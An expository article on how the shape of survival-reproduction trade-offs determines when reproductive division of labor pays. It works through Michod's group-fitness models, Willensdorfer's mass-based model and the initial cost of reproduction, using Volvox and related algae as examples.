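# Convex trade-offs between survival and reproduction, and when reproductive specialization pays

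## Survival, reproduction and the shape of a trade-off

In a reproductive division of labor, only some members of a group reproduce the group. Colonies of social insects divide the work this way between queens and workers. An animal's body divides it between germ cells, the only cells that can pass into the next generation, and all its other cells. This is puzzling because natural selection works through reproduction, so it is not obvious why selection among groups would favor a group with sterile members over one of the same size in which every member breeds.

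Life-history theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms divide their effort between survival and reproduction. In this theory, the answer depends on the shape of a trade-off, meaning how much survival a member gives up for each unit of reproduction it gains.

### A swimming colony

*Volvox carteri*, a green alga of ponds and lakes, shows the arrangement in almost its simplest form. Each colony is a transparent sphere a few tenths of a millimeter across, with only two kinds of cell. According to *Volvox and volvocine green algae* (Umen, 2020), a colony has about 2,000 small cells near the surface, each with two flagella (whip-like threads that beat to drive the colony through the water), and 12 to 16 large cells without flagella. The large cells, fewer than one in a hundred of the total, divide to form new colonies inside the old one. The small cells never divide,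 and they die after the young colonies have hatched.

Here the colony is the group and each cell is a member. The small cells are its soma, the sterile members that serve survival, and the large cells are its germ, the members devoted to reproduction. Both kinds are specialists because they put all or nearly all their effort into one job, whereas a generalist puts effort into both. *Eudorina elegans*, a relative of *Volvox* with 4 to 32 cells to a colony, ordinarily consists of generalists. Davison, Nedelcu and colleagues (2025) write in *Plasticity and the evolution of group-level regulation of cellular differentiation* that every cell has flagella and later grows and divides into a daughter colony. *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a single-celled relative, also does both jobs, one after the other.

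A single-celled alga with flagella cannot swim and divide at the same time. *Asymmetry, division of labour and the evolution of ageing in multicellular organisms* explains that the small structures that anchor the flagella are also needed for cell division. A dividing cell therefore stops swimming and risks sinking out of the light. Not all single-celled swimmers face this conflict. Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat note in *Group Transformation* that in *Barbulanympha* the equivalent structure serves movement and division at once.

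Kinship partly explains how sterile cells can evolve. All the cells of a *Volvox* colony descend from one cell, so a sterile cell's genes reach the next generation through the colony's germ cells. But *Eudorina* colonies are also clones, and they ordinarily have no sterile cells. Michod (2006) concludes in *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality* that close kinship is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of specialization. Something else must make a colony with sterile cells leave more daughter colonies than a colony of generalists of the same size.

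### Fitness as survival times reproduction

Comparing the two colonies takes a measure of success. Viability is a contribution to survival, written v for one member and V for the group. Fecundity is a contribution to reproduction, written b for one member and B for the group. Group fitness, W, is the expected number of offspring groups, and the basic model sets it equal to the product of the two:

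W = V × B

Doulcier and colleagues justify the multiplication with a simple life cycle. Suppose that 1,000 organisms are born, a fifth of them live to maturity, and each adult leaves ten offspring and then dies. The 200 adults leave 2,000 offspring, or 0.2 × 10 = 2 for every organism born, so the population doubles each generation.

This reasoning assumes that generations do not overlap, which suits the algae because parent colonies die once their daughters hatch. In *Life-history evolution and the origin of multicellularity*, Michod, Viossat and colleagues (2006) add that most of their qualitative results do not require fitness to be exactly the product of V and B. These results hold as long as fitness rises with both V and B, and is zero if and only if either of them is zero.

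One can picture fitness as the area of a rectangle with sides V and B. For a given sum of V and B, the area is larger when the sides are closer in length. A 9 by 1 rectangle has an area of 9, while a 5 by 5 rectangle has an area of 25. Lengthening the longer side of a thin rectangle also adds little area. Extending the 9 to 10 adds only 1, whereas extending one side of the 5 by 5 rectangle to 6 adds 5.

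If either side has length zero, the area is zero, and a lone cell's lineage ends. A cell with no fecundity may swim for a long time but leaves no descendants, and one with no viability dies before it can divide. A lone cell must therefore be a generalist, with at least some viability and some fecundity.

A group avoids this requirement because the model adds up the members' contributions before multiplying. V is the sum of the v's, and B is the sum of the b's. If one member has v = 1 and b = 0, and another has v = 0 and b = 1, each has a fitness of zero alone. Together they have V = 1 and B = 1, so the pair has a fitness of 1.

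Michod defends this order of operations on biological grounds. In the algae, many flagella beat together to move the whole colony before any cell divides, so the germ cells benefit from swimming they did not do. Some versions of the model use averages instead of sums, which rescales the fitness of every group of a given size by the same factor and does not change which arrangement is better.

Adding up the cells' contributions is still a simplification. Michod and colleagues think it reasonable for fecundity but more questionable for viability, especially as groups grow larger and more integrated. The sum also ignores where each cell sits in the colony.

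### Convex, linear and concave curves

A member's trade-off curve, v(b), gives the highest viability v it can reach at each level of fecundity b. On a graph with fecundity on the horizontal axis and viability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1, the curve slopes down from the top left corner to the bottom right. A member that only helps the group survive sits at the top left (b = 0, v = 1), and one that only reproduces sits at the bottom right (b = 1, v = 0). Specialists lie at or near the ends of the curve, with generalists in between. A member can fall below the curve, but selection pushes members toward it because more of either quantity raises fitness.

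A chord is a straight line joining two points on the trade-off curve. The trade-off is convex if the curve between any two points lies below their chord, and concave if it lies above. A compromise between the two jobs does poorly when the trade-off is convex and well when it is concave. A linear trade-off coincides with its chords. The chord from corner to corner has its midpoint at v = 0.5 and b = 0.5. A generalist that achieves 0.25 of each falls below that midpoint, and one that achieves 0.71 of each rises above it. The midpoint is also the average contribution of two opposite specialists, and the proof that convexity favors them starts from this fact.

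Much of the literature describes the same shapes in terms of returns on effort. Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, call returns accelerating when twice the investment yields more than twice the result. Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020), in *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*, put this into a formula. Let e be the share of a member's effort that goes to survival, so that 1 − e goes to reproduction, and raise each share to the same power α, the returns exponent:

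v = e^α and b = (1 − e)^α

Doubling the effort quadruples the output when α = 2, but multiplies it by only about 1.41 when α = 0.5. The table gives the resulting points for two ways of dividing effort.

| Returns exponent α | Shape of the curve | v and b with effort split evenly | v and b with 80% of effort on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | convex | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.64 and 0.04 |
| 1 | linear | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
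| 0.5 | concave | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.89 and 0.45 |

The sum v + b is 1 along the corner-to-corner chord, less than 1 in both entries for α = 2, and more than 1 in both entries for α = 0.5.

A little algebra shows that the pattern holds along the whole curve. Eliminating e from the two formulas gives

v^(1/α) + b^(1/α) = 1

and the slope of this curve is −(v/b)^(1 − 1/α). Moving to the right, v falls and b rises, so the ratio v/b shrinks. When α is greater than 1, the exponent on that ratio is positive and the downhill slope becomes gentler, which makes the curve convex. When α is less than 1, the exponent is negative and the slope becomes steeper, which makes the curve concave. At α = 1 the slope is −1 throughout.

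The difference matters most near the ends of the curve, where a cell puts nearly all its effort into one job. Suppose a sterile helper moves a tenth of its effort into reproduction. On the convex curve (α = 2), its viability drops from 1 to 0.81 and its fecundity rises from 0 to only 0.01. On the concave curve (α = 0.5), it loses about 0.05 of viability and gains about 0.32 of fecundity. Accelerating returns, which make the curve convex, can arise when a cell has to invest a fixed amount of effort before it can produce any offspring.

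The match between exponent and shape depends on both jobs having the same exponent, or on one of them being linear, as in the worked models of Cooper and colleagues. Otherwise, the curve can be partly concave and partly convex. For example, if viability (v) is the square of the effort spent on it and fecundity (b) is the square root of the effort spent on it, then v = (1 − b²)², which is concave up to a fecundity of about 0.58 and convex beyond it.

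Authors also differ in which trade-offs they call convex and concave. Ehrlich, Becks and Gaedke (2017), in *Trait–fitness relationships determine how trade-off shapes affect species coexistence*, use the standard mathematical definition, in which a convex curve has a positive second derivative, and warn that some earlier studies reverse the terms. *Species matter for predicting the functioning of evolving microbial communities*, for instance, calls a trade-off concave when an exponent above 1 penalizes generalists. One likely source of confusion is that the region under a concave curve, which contains everything a member could do, is a convex set. "Strong" and "weak" are also common names for convex and concave trade-offs.

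### What the curve cannot settle alone

A trade-off curve shows what is possible, but predicting what will evolve also requires a fitness function, which ranks the possibilities, and a unit of selection, the entity whose success counts. In *Adaptive Walks on Changing Landscapes*, Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz (2004) explain a graphical method for combining these, which the ecologist Richard Levins introduced in 1962. One draws lines of equal fitness over the trade-off curve, like contours on a map, and finds the point on the curve that reaches the highest contour. If the contours are straight, a concave curve gives an intermediate optimum and a convex curve puts the optimum at one end.

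When fitness is a product, however, the contours are curved. For a lone cell, each contour joins the points where v × b has the same value, so it is a hyperbola, which is convex. This convexity comes from the multiplication, whatever the cell's physiology, and is separate from the convexity of a trade-off curve.

Confusing the two leads to a wrong prediction for lone cells. On the convex curve with α = 2, a lone cell does best as a generalist, with v = 0.25, b = 0.25 and a fitness of 0.0625, while a complete specialist has zero fitness. The curve and the fitness contour touch at the generalist's point, where both have a slope of −1. The contour bends more sharply there, with a second derivative of 8 against the curve's 4, so the rest of the curve lies below the contour, where fitness is lower.

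The outcome changes when selection acts on groups. Michod and colleagues find that the contours for a single cell joining an existing group are also convex, but their formula implies that these contours flatten as the group grows. One cell changes the totals of a large group only slightly, and the contours are nearly straight over that small range. Levins's rule for straight contours then applies approximately, so a convex trade-off curve favors specialization of the new cell in either survival or reproduction.

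Michod illustrates the contrast with the convex curve v = exp(−4b). A cell living alone does best at b = 0.25, where its viability is about 0.37 and its fitness about 0.092. In simulated groups of six cells with the same curve, where selection acted only between groups, each cell came to specialize completely in either survival or reproduction.

Even when selection acts on groups, whether specialization pays depends on how group fitness is calculated. If a group's fitness were the average of its cells' separate products, v × b, rather than the product of their pooled contributions, a sterile cell would add nothing, however well it swam. Every cell would then do best at the same intermediate effort as a lone cell. Michod considers this alternative and rejects it for the algae because their swimming is a joint effort.

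Ecologists face the same difficulty when they study which species can coexist. Ehrlich and colleagues modeled algae with a trade-off between resisting a predator and taking up scarce nutrients. Because one of these traits affected fitness nonlinearly, an intermediate type could survive under a slightly convex trade-off, as it could under a concave one. They propose classifying trade-offs as "extreme-favoring" or "intermediate-favoring" based on their outcome, and describing the shape of the curve separately.

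## The proof that convex curves favor specialists

The average contribution of two opposite specialists is the midpoint of the chord joining the ends of the trade-off curve. Two generalists can do better only if the curve rises above that chord. Michod and colleagues turn this observation into a proof for groups of any size.

Their optimization model finds the division of effort that gives a group of N cells the highest fitness. All the cells have the same trade-off curve v(b), which falls from a maximum v_max at b = 0 to zero at b = b_max. Each cell can be at any point on the curve, independently of the others. Selection acts only between groups, which suits colonies of clones. As before, V and B are sums over the cells and fitness is W = V × B. With N fixed, the only variables to choose are the N fecundities, since the curve then gives each cell's viability.

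### Changing two cells at once

For any two cells in the group with fecundities b₁ ≤ b₂, lowering b₁ by a small amount d and raising b₂ by d leaves total fecundity B unchanged, so group fitness rises or falls with V.

The first cell gains viability as it moves left along the curve, and the second loses viability as it moves right. The change in V is the gain minus the loss:

ΔV = [v(b₁ − d) − v(b₁)] − [v(b₂) − v(b₂ + d)]

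Each bracket is the drop in the curve over a step of width d, and the gaining cell's step lies further to the left. A convex curve is steeper on the left, so the gain exceeds the loss and V rises. A concave curve is steeper on the right, so the loss exceeds the gain and V falls. On a straight line the gain and loss are equal, so V does not change.

For example, suppose two cells split their effort evenly on the convex curve with returns exponent α = 2, so each has viability v = 0.25 and fecundity b = 0.25. Lowering the first cell's fecundity by 0.1 and raising the second's by 0.1 increases the first cell's viability by about 0.125 and reduces the second's by about 0.083. On the concave curve with α = 0.5, both cells start with v and b at about 0.71, and the same changes in fecundity increase the first cell's viability by about 0.088 and reduce the second's by about 0.117.

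Changing two cells together matters because a cell that moves alone toward survival raises V but lowers B, and the resulting imbalance can cancel the benefit. Suppose a generalist on the α = 2 curve moves a tenth of its total effort from reproduction to survival, reaching v = 0.36 and b = 0.16. If it lives alone, its fitness falls from 0.0625 to 0.0576. In a pair, the same move barely changes group fitness. In a group of four, it raises group fitness from 1 to about 1.01, or to about 1.04 if a second cell makes the opposite move.

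### The three cases

If the curve is strictly concave, moving any two cells with different fecundities to their average raises V and leaves B unchanged. In the best group, every cell therefore has the same fecundity b. Group fitness is then N² × b × v(b), so the best b maximizes each cell's own product of viability and fecundity, as it would for a cell living alone. Michod and colleagues caution that the best fecundity does not depend on group size only if cell viabilities are additive and the curve does not change with group size.

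A linear curve has the form v = v_max − kb, where k is the slope v_max/b_max. Adding up over the group gives V = N × v_max − kB, so the group's viability depends only on its total fecundity and not on which cells supply it. Fitness is then

W = (N × v_max − kB) × B

which is a parabola in B. It peaks at B = N × b_max/2, where W = N² × v_max × b_max/4. Any arrangement with this total fecundity is equally good, including a group of identical generalists and a group split evenly between soma and germ. Selection is indifferent.

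If the curve is strictly convex, any two cells with intermediate fecundities could raise V if one's fecundity rose and the other's fell by the same amount. The best group can therefore contain at most one unspecialized cell. A convex curve lies below the straight line between the same endpoints, so no group on it can have a higher fitness than the linear case's maximum, N² × v_max × b_max/4. An even-numbered group with half its cells in soma and half in germ reaches that maximum, so this split is optimal.

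In an odd-numbered group, the leftover cell may or may not specialize. Consider three cells with maximum outputs of 1, one of them soma and one germ. At α = 2, group fitness is 2 if the third cell also specializes and 1.56 if it splits its effort evenly. At α = 1.1, where the curve is only slightly convex, the even split is better, at about 2.15 against 2. A lone cell is the extreme case of an odd-numbered group, which is why it remains a generalist even on a convex curve.

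When the curve is convex in some places and concave in others, its shape alone does not determine whether specialization is best. Michod and colleagues can show only that the best group has at most one cell at an intermediate point where the curve is locally convex.

### Four cells

A group of four cells, each with maximum outputs of 1, shows the size of the effect. Two somatic and two germ cells give V = 2 and B = 2, so W = VB = 4. The returns exponent α doesn't affect this result, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. A generalist that splits its effort evenly contributes 0.5^α to each total, so a group of four generalists has a fitness of (4 × 0.5^α)², or 4^(2 − α).

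| Arrangement | W at α = 2 | W at α = 1 | W at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two soma, two germ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One soma, one germ, two generalists | 2.25 | 4 | 5.83 |
| Four generalists | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The specialists' fitness is 4^(α − 1) times that of the generalists, and the same ratio holds for any even number of cells. So on a fixed curve, a colony of 2,000 cells gains proportionally no more from specialization than a colony of two. Yet among the volvocine algae, only the larger colonies have sterile cells. Michod and colleagues explain this by arguing that the curve changes as colonies get larger.

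### The covariance effect

Michod describes the same advantage in statistical terms. Dividing W by N² gives the product of the cells' mean viability and mean fecundity:

W/N² = mean(v) × mean(b)

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so

Cov(v, b) = mean(vb) − mean(v) × mean(b)

Rearranging this and substituting it into the first equation gives

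W/N² = mean(vb) − Cov(v, b)

The term mean(vb) is the average fitness the cells would have if each depended only on its own viability and fecundity. Covariance is negative when cells with high viability tend to have low fecundity, so subtracting it increases the group's fitness.

In the four-cell group of specialists, every cell has vb = 0, so the mean cell fitness is 0. Mean viability and mean fecundity are both 0.5, so the covariance is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The identity then gives W/N² = 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, which matches the direct calculation, 4/16. In a group of four identical generalists, the covariance is 0, so W/N² equals the fitness of a single cell: 0.0625 at α = 2, 0.25 at α = 1 and 0.5 at α = 0.5.

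The identity is algebraic and holds for every curve, so a negative covariance does not show that specialization pays. At α = 0.5, the specialists also have a covariance of −0.25, but generalists have twice their group fitness because their mean cell fitness is much higher. In Michod's simulations, group fitness on a convex curve rose over the generations while mean cell fitness fell to nearly zero. On linear and concave curves, chance differences between cells produced some covariance at first, but it declined to zero as the cells became alike.

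Michod interprets the convex result as a transfer of fitness from the cells to the group, in which both germ and soma are altruists because either would do badly alone. Doulcier and colleagues accept the mechanism but argue that fitness, which predicts evolutionary success, cannot pass from one entity to another. A somatic cell with vb = 0 is alive and shares its genotype with the germ cells, so both kinds of cell have the same long-run prospects. They report a later interpretation in which vb is the fitness a cell would have without its group. This interpretation leaves the mathematics unchanged and removes the paradox of a living cell with zero fitness.

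### Other measures of fitness

The pair argument doesn't require fitness to be exactly the product of V and B. It holds B constant and raises V, which improves any measure of fitness that increases with V. Suppose extra swimming power helps a colony less and less once it can hold its place in the light. The colony would still gain if two generalists on a convex curve moved in opposite directions along it, because the colony would swim better with no loss of fecundity.

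The half-and-half split is more fragile. Tverskoi, Makarenkov and Aleskerov (2018), in *Modeling functional specialization of a cell colony under different fecundity and viability*, replace the simple product with

W = B^p × V^q

where p and q are positive weights for the importance of fecundity and viability. A convex curve still leaves at most one cell unspecialized, but the weights now determine the numbers of soma and germ. If a share g of the cells is germ and the rest soma, fitness is proportional to g^p × (1 − g)^q, which peaks at g = p/(p + q). Equal weights give one half. If viability has twice the weight of fecundity, a third of the cells should be germ. Tverskoi and colleagues connect this with an observation in volvocine algae, which generally have more somatic cells in still water, where swimming matters more, than in mixed water.

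Tverskoi and colleagues also found that a limited resource can reverse this result. Specialists on a convex curve produce more in total than generalists, so they also use more of any resource that both jobs require. When the researchers capped that resource tightly enough, specialization was no longer possible, and the best colony had no specialists despite its convex curve.

Viability need not be a sum either. Michod and colleagues keep B as a sum but let V be any function of all the cells' fecundities. If that function is strictly convex, shifting a little fecundity between two intermediate cells must raise V in at least one of the two directions, so again at most one cell can remain unspecialized. If the function is strictly concave and the cells are interchangeable, they should all be the same. The relevant curvature is now that of the group's viability, and measuring one cell's trade-off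 may not reveal it.

### Comparison with breeding once

Life-history theory had already linked convexity to specialization across an organism's ages. In *Selection for Optimal Life Histories*, Schaffer (1974) asked how much effort an organism should put into reproduction at each age. If fertility and survival after breeding are both concave functions of reproductive effort, the best life history is to breed repeatedly. If both are convex, evolution most often leads to an organism that puts no effort into reproduction until its last age, then puts in everything and dies, as Pacific salmon do. Michod and colleagues compare the ages of such an organism to the cells of a group.

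In Schaffer's problem, an organism's total reproductive effort can vary as well as its timing, whereas in the pair argument the group's total fecundity is fixed and only the cells that supply it change. An organism also goes through its ages in sequence, so an animal that postpones breeding may die first, but a colony's cells work at the same time, so one can swim while another reproduces.

Schaffer's results for convex functions are also less clear-cut. Repeated breeding is sometimes an alternative outcome, although it may not last. With more realistic functions that mix convex and concave shapes, breeding once and breeding repeatedly can both be stable, and which one a species reaches depends on where it starts. Schaffer suggests that this may explain why salmon and trout of two related genera, *Oncorhynchus* and *Salmo*, live so differently. In the cell model, by contrast, a group with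 two or more generalists on a convex curve is never at a stable optimum, provided that two cells can change in opposite directions.

### What the proof assumes

Doulcier and colleagues list five assumptions behind the model as its authors apply it to the algae:

1. Fitness is viability times fecundity.
2. A group's viability and fecundity are sums or averages of its cells' contributions.
3. Each cell faces a trade-off between viability and fecundity.
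4. Each cell makes the contribution that is best for the group.
5. The trade-off becomes convex in large groups because of an initial cost of reproduction, the survival effort a cell must give up before it produces any offspring.

The proof assumes that cells contribute optimally rather than deriving this from natural selection, so it identifies the best group but does not show that evolution will reach it. Doulcier and colleagues give several reasons why it might not. Cells that share a developmental program may be unable to change independently. The environment may have altered the trade-off too recently for the cells to have adapted. There may also be no path of viable mutations to the best arrangement.

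The four-cell group shows how the last of these can happen. Suppose three cells are soma and one is germ, on the convex curve with α = 2. Fitness is 3, and turning one somatic cell into a germ cell would raise it to 4. But if that cell moves only a tenth of its effort into reproduction, V drops to 2.81 while B rises to just 1.01, and fitness falls to about 2.84. Fitness stays below 3 until the cell has moved more than half its effort. Selection on small changes would therefore keep the group at the less fit three-to-one split, although a mutation that switched the cell's role in one step could bring it to two somatic and two germ cells.

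*Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation* notes that models of this kind, including those of Michod and Tverskoi, also leave out how a group grows. They optimize only the adult, so two adults with the same cells count as equally good even if one is much harder to produce.

Because the sums ignore position, Doulcier and colleagues compare the group to a beanbag, whose contents can be shaken into any order without changing the total. But position matters in the cyanobacterium *Anabaena*, which grows as a filament of photosynthesizing cells. When usable nitrogen runs short, some of these cells turn into heterocysts, which capture nitrogen from the air and never divide again. Heterocysts sit at regular intervals, with 10 to 15 ordinary cells between them, and exchange nitrogen compounds for carbon compounds with their neighbors. A simple sum would give the same fitness to a filament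 with all its heterocysts at one end, even though most of the other cells would be far from a source of nitrogen. When position matters, the shape of the trade-off curve may no longer decide whether specialists do better.

Simple sums also imply that raising any cell's fecundity always raises the group's. Doulcier and colleagues doubt that this holds without limit, because cells that multiply too fast could disrupt the production of new groups.

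Trade-offs between survival and reproduction can arise from physics, genetics or the presence of predators and parasites. Doulcier and colleagues note that biologists have difficulty demonstrating such trade-offs, let alone measuring them. The proof depends on the curvature of the trade-off, but in 2006 Michod and colleagues, quoting a review, wrote that no known study had detailed this curvature for any life-history trade-off in a specific organism.

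### How many cells should reproduce

The model's most specific prediction is that half the cells should be germ cells, but *Volvox carteri* has about 2,000 somatic cells and at most 16 germ cells. Taken literally, W = V × B would give such a colony a fitness of 2,000 × 16 = 32,000, in units of the cells' maximum outputs. An even split of the same 2,016 cells would have a fitness of 1,008 × 1,008, or about 1,016,000, roughly 32 times as much.

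Unequal weights are not a plausible explanation for this gap. In Tverskoi and colleagues' version, viability would need about 125 times the weight of fecundity to justify 2,000 somatic cells for 16 germ cells. Michod and colleagues attribute the higher ratio of somatic to germ cells in the larger species to a rising initial cost of reproduction. But as long as viabilities are additive, the best share of somatic cells under their formula never exceeds one half, even with that cost.

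Part of the discrepancy comes from counting cells that differ greatly in size. *On the Evolution of Differentiated Multicellularity* (Willensdorfer, 2009) presents a model that tracks their mass. The model takes the two cell types as given and calculates how many of each an organism should have to maximize fitness, defined as the rate at which the organism turns existing biomass into new biomass. Fitness has three components. Two reduce it, because the mass of the somatic cells is lost in each generation and larger organisms grow more slowly relative to their mass. The third increases it through a shared trait, such as swimming power, to which all the cells contribute.

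For R reproductive cells and S somatic cells, fitness is proportional to

R / (R + sS)^(1 + γ) × f(aR + S)

Here, s is the mass of a somatic cell relative to a reproductive one, and a is how much a reproductive cell contributes to the shared trait relative to a somatic cell. The exponent γ, about 1/4 for small organisms, sets how steeply growth slows with size. The function f converts the trait into a benefit.

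The simplest case has N cells of equal mass, a fixed total and a benefit proportional to the trait. Fitness is then proportional to R × [N − (1 − a)R], which peaks at

R = N / [2(1 − a)]

If reproductive cells add nothing to swimming (a = 0), half the cells should reproduce, as in the model of Michod and colleagues. If they contribute a quarter as much as somatic cells, the best share rises to two thirds. If they contribute half as much or more, the organism should have no somatic cells.

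The best proportion of somatic cells also depends on the shape of the benefit function, which is separate from the shape of a cell's trade-off curve. Willensdorfer finds that the best organism has even fewer somatic cells when each addition to swimming power helps less than the last. Somatic cells should make up more than half the biomass only when the benefit accelerates, for example because a colony gains little until its swimming power passes some threshold.

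These limits apply to mass, so small somatic cells can still be very numerous. If total size can also evolve and reproductive cells contribute nothing to the shared trait, Willensdorfer's general formula for the best fraction of reproductive cells reduces to s/(s + γ). With γ = 1/4 and cells of equal mass (s = 1), the best fraction is 80%. If a somatic cell has only 1/500 the mass of a mature reproductive cell (s = 1/500), it is 0.8%, which is about the proportion in *Volvox carteri*. Soma makes up a fifth of the organism's mass in both cases.

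Willensdorfer also suggests how such a difference in size could evolve. Many cells must reach a minimum size before they can divide, but sterile somatic cells don't have to. As somatic cells shrink, they take fewer resources to make, so the organism does best with more of them, which strengthens selection for smaller ones. Once they are small and numerous, the reproductive cells add so little to swimming that they can stop doing it.

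Measurements of volvocine algae fit this account better than equal numbers of reproductive and somatic cells would. Germ tissue outweighs somatic tissue in every species in the data Willensdorfer used. The formula matches the observed fractions of reproductive cells well with γ = 1/4 and best with γ = 1/5. The smallest colonies with sterile cells have 32 cells, of which 4, 8 or 16 are somatic. Because the model takes the relative size of the cells from the data, the match supports its account of proportions but does not test whether a convex trade-off produced the specialists.

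The answer is almost the opposite when the benefit is a scarce nutrient, which has to be divided among the colony's reproductive cells, rather than swimming, which carries them all at once. In a variant of the model, Willensdorfer lets the benefit depend on how much of such a resource each reproductive cell receives, (aR + S)/R, so each additional reproductive cell reduces the others' share. When the organism's size can also evolve, the best number of reproductive cells is one.

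## What makes the curve convex

The proof takes the curve's shape as given, so it doesn't explain why a cell's trade-off would be convex. Theorists offer two main causes. Reproduction may require a fixed investment before it yields anything, or working on either survival or reproduction may make a cell worse at the other.

### The initial cost of reproduction

Michod and colleagues find a fixed investment in how volvocine algae reproduce. A young colony already has all the cells it will ever have and grows only by enlarging them and the matrix between them. In many species, a reproducing cell therefore grows to about N times its original size, where N is the number of cells in the new colony, before dividing several times in quick succession. In a 32-cell *Eudorina* colony, for example, each cell grows about 32-fold and then divides five times. Flowers and mating displays are similar investments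 in other organisms.

Let e again be the share of a cell's effort that goes to survival, and let c be the initial effort that reproduction requires, as a share of the same total. Viability is proportional to survival effort, v = v_max × e. Fecundity stays at zero until reproductive effort exceeds c, then rises in a straight line to b_max. The table shows the result for c = 0.2 and v_max = b_max = 1.

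| Effort on survival | v | b |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 |

On a graph, the curve drops straight down the vertical axis from v_max to v₀ = v_max × (1 − c), and then runs in a straight line to b_max:

v = v₀ × (1 − b/b_max)

A generalist with half the maximum fecundity has a viability of 0.4, which is below the 0.5 on the straight line between the two specialists. The curve is therefore convex overall, although it consists of two straight segments.

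Michod and colleagues call the difference v_max − v₀ a bonus for sterility, because a cell that never begins to reproduce keeps it. Only a group can use this bonus, because a lone cell has to reproduce.

### How large the cost must be

Suppose a colony consists of N − 1 generalists, each halfway along the sloping part of the curve with fecundity b_max/2 and viability v₀/2. A new cell with viability v and fecundity b changes group fitness from V × B to (V + v) × (B + b), which is an increase of

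bV + vB + bv

If the new cell is sterile, b is zero and v is v_max, so it adds v_max × B. If it is a generalist like the others, it adds v₀ × B + v₀ × b_max/4. Sterility is better when

(v_max − v₀) × B > v₀ × b_max/4

The left side is the bonus, which counts for more in a colony with more fecundity for it to multiply. The right side is the loss from upsetting the balance between viability and fecundity, and it does not depend on the colony's size. Substituting v₀ = v_max × (1 − c) and solving for c gives the critical cost:

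c > b_max / (4B + b_max)

The existing cells have a total fecundity of B = (N − 1) × b_max/2, so the critical cost simplifies to 1/(2N − 1). The last cell of a four-cell colony should be sterile only if the initial cost exceeds a seventh of its effort, or about 14%. The threshold is 1.6% in a 32-cell colony and 0.025% in a 2,000-cell colony. For a lone cell it is 100%, so a lone cell should never be sterile.

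With c = 0.2, the fourth cell brings group fitness to 3.3 if it is sterile and 3.2 if it is a generalist. With c = 0.1, the generalist is better, bringing group fitness to 3.6, compared with about 3.53 for a sterile cell. A pure germ cell is never the best first specialist in this setting, because it loses the generalist's balance between survival and reproduction and gains no bonus.

The threshold exists only because the other cells cannot respond. If they can, any initial cost favors specialization. Suppose four generalists have c = 0.1, a total viability of 1.8 and a total fecundity of 2. When one becomes sterile, the other three can each raise their fecundity from 1/2 to 2/3, which keeps the total at 2. Total viability rises to 1.9, and group fitness rises from 3.6 to 3.8. By the pair argument of the previous section, turning one generalist into soma and another into germ gives the same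 result. With a linear curve, specialization leaves group fitness unchanged, so even a tiny bonus favors it.

The right calculation depends on how variation arises. The threshold applies to a mutation that sterilizes only one cell, but not to a developmental change that shifts several cells at once. In a colony of thousands of cells, the threshold is so low that the difference hardly matters.

### Sterile cells on a concave curve

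A large enough initial cost can make sterility pay even on a concave curve, which normally favors generalists. Suppose every cell that reproduces has the viability

v(b) = 1 − b²

for fecundities above 0 and up to b_max = 1. A cell that reproduces only slightly has a viability just below 1. A sterile cell avoids the initial cost, so its viability, v_max, is higher than 1.

In the best colony of N generalists, each cell maximizes the product of its fecundity b and its viability v = 1 − b², which gives b ≈ 0.58 and v = 2/3. If one cell becomes sterile, the colony loses 1/N of its fecundity. In a large colony, total viability must rise by more than 1/N to compensate, which is more than one generalist contributes. The sterile cell must also replace the viability it contributed as a generalist, so sterility benefits the colony only if v_max exceeds 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. Beginning to reproduce must therefore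 remove more than a quarter of a sterile cell's viability.

When v_max is just above 4/3, the best colony is a mixture of sterile helpers and generalists that both swim and reproduce. Michod and colleagues find the best fecundity for these generalists by drawing a straight line from the sterile cell's point on the vertical axis so that it just touches the curve. In this example, the line touches at b = √(v_max − 1), and the best share of sterile cells is (3v_max − 4)/(4v_max − 4).

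| Viability of a sterile cell | Share of sterile cells | v and b of the other cells | W/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0% | 0.67 and 0.58 | 0.385 |
| 1.50 | 25% | 0.50 and 0.71 | 0.398 |
| 1.80 | 44% | 0.20 and 0.89 | 0.453 |
| 2.00 | 50% | 0 and 1 | 0.500 |

As sterile cells get better at survival, the other cells can contribute less to survival and more to reproduction. At v_max = 2, the other cells become pure germ. From that value upward, the chord between the two specialists lies above the whole curve, as it does when the trade-off is convex, and an even split between soma and germ is best.

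The intermediate arrangement is fitter than either extreme. With v_max = 1.5, a group of four with one sterile cell and three generalists has a fitness of 6.36, compared with 6.16 for four generalists and 6 for two soma and two germ cells.

The analysis also predicts that sterile helpers must appear before specialized germ cells, because all the reproducing cells should still have the same fecundity, as on any concave curve. Some living algae resemble the intermediate stage. Michod and colleagues describe a mutant of *Volvox carteri* whose germ cells swim before they reproduce, and they liken it to ordinary colonies of *Volvox aureus*.

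Small groups need a larger bonus because fewer cells share the extra reproduction. Suppose v_max = 1.35, slightly above the threshold for large colonies. If one cell in a group of four becomes sterile, each of the others must raise its fecundity from 0.58 to 0.77 to keep total fecundity constant. That moves them to a steeper part of the curve, where their viability falls from 0.67 to 0.41, and the group's total viability drops from 2.67 to 2.57. In a group of 32, the others only need to raise their fecundity from 0.58 to 0.60, and total viability rises very slightly. The exact solution for this example gives a threshold of about 1.52 for two cells, 1.40 for four and 1.34 for 32.

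Mutants of *Volvox carteri* give a rough idea of the bonus in a real colony. In the mutant *regA*, about 235 cells that would normally stay sterile also reproduce. According to Michod and colleagues, a swimming cell in these colonies exerts on average about half as much force as one in a normal colony. In a double mutant, all roughly 561 cells first swim and then reproduce, and the average force is about a quarter of normal. If swimming force is a fair measure of viability, a sterile cell is worth two to four generalists, which is at or above the factor of two that soma needs on a concave curve. But these mutants are disrupted versions of a specialized species, and the best possible colony of generalists might swim better.

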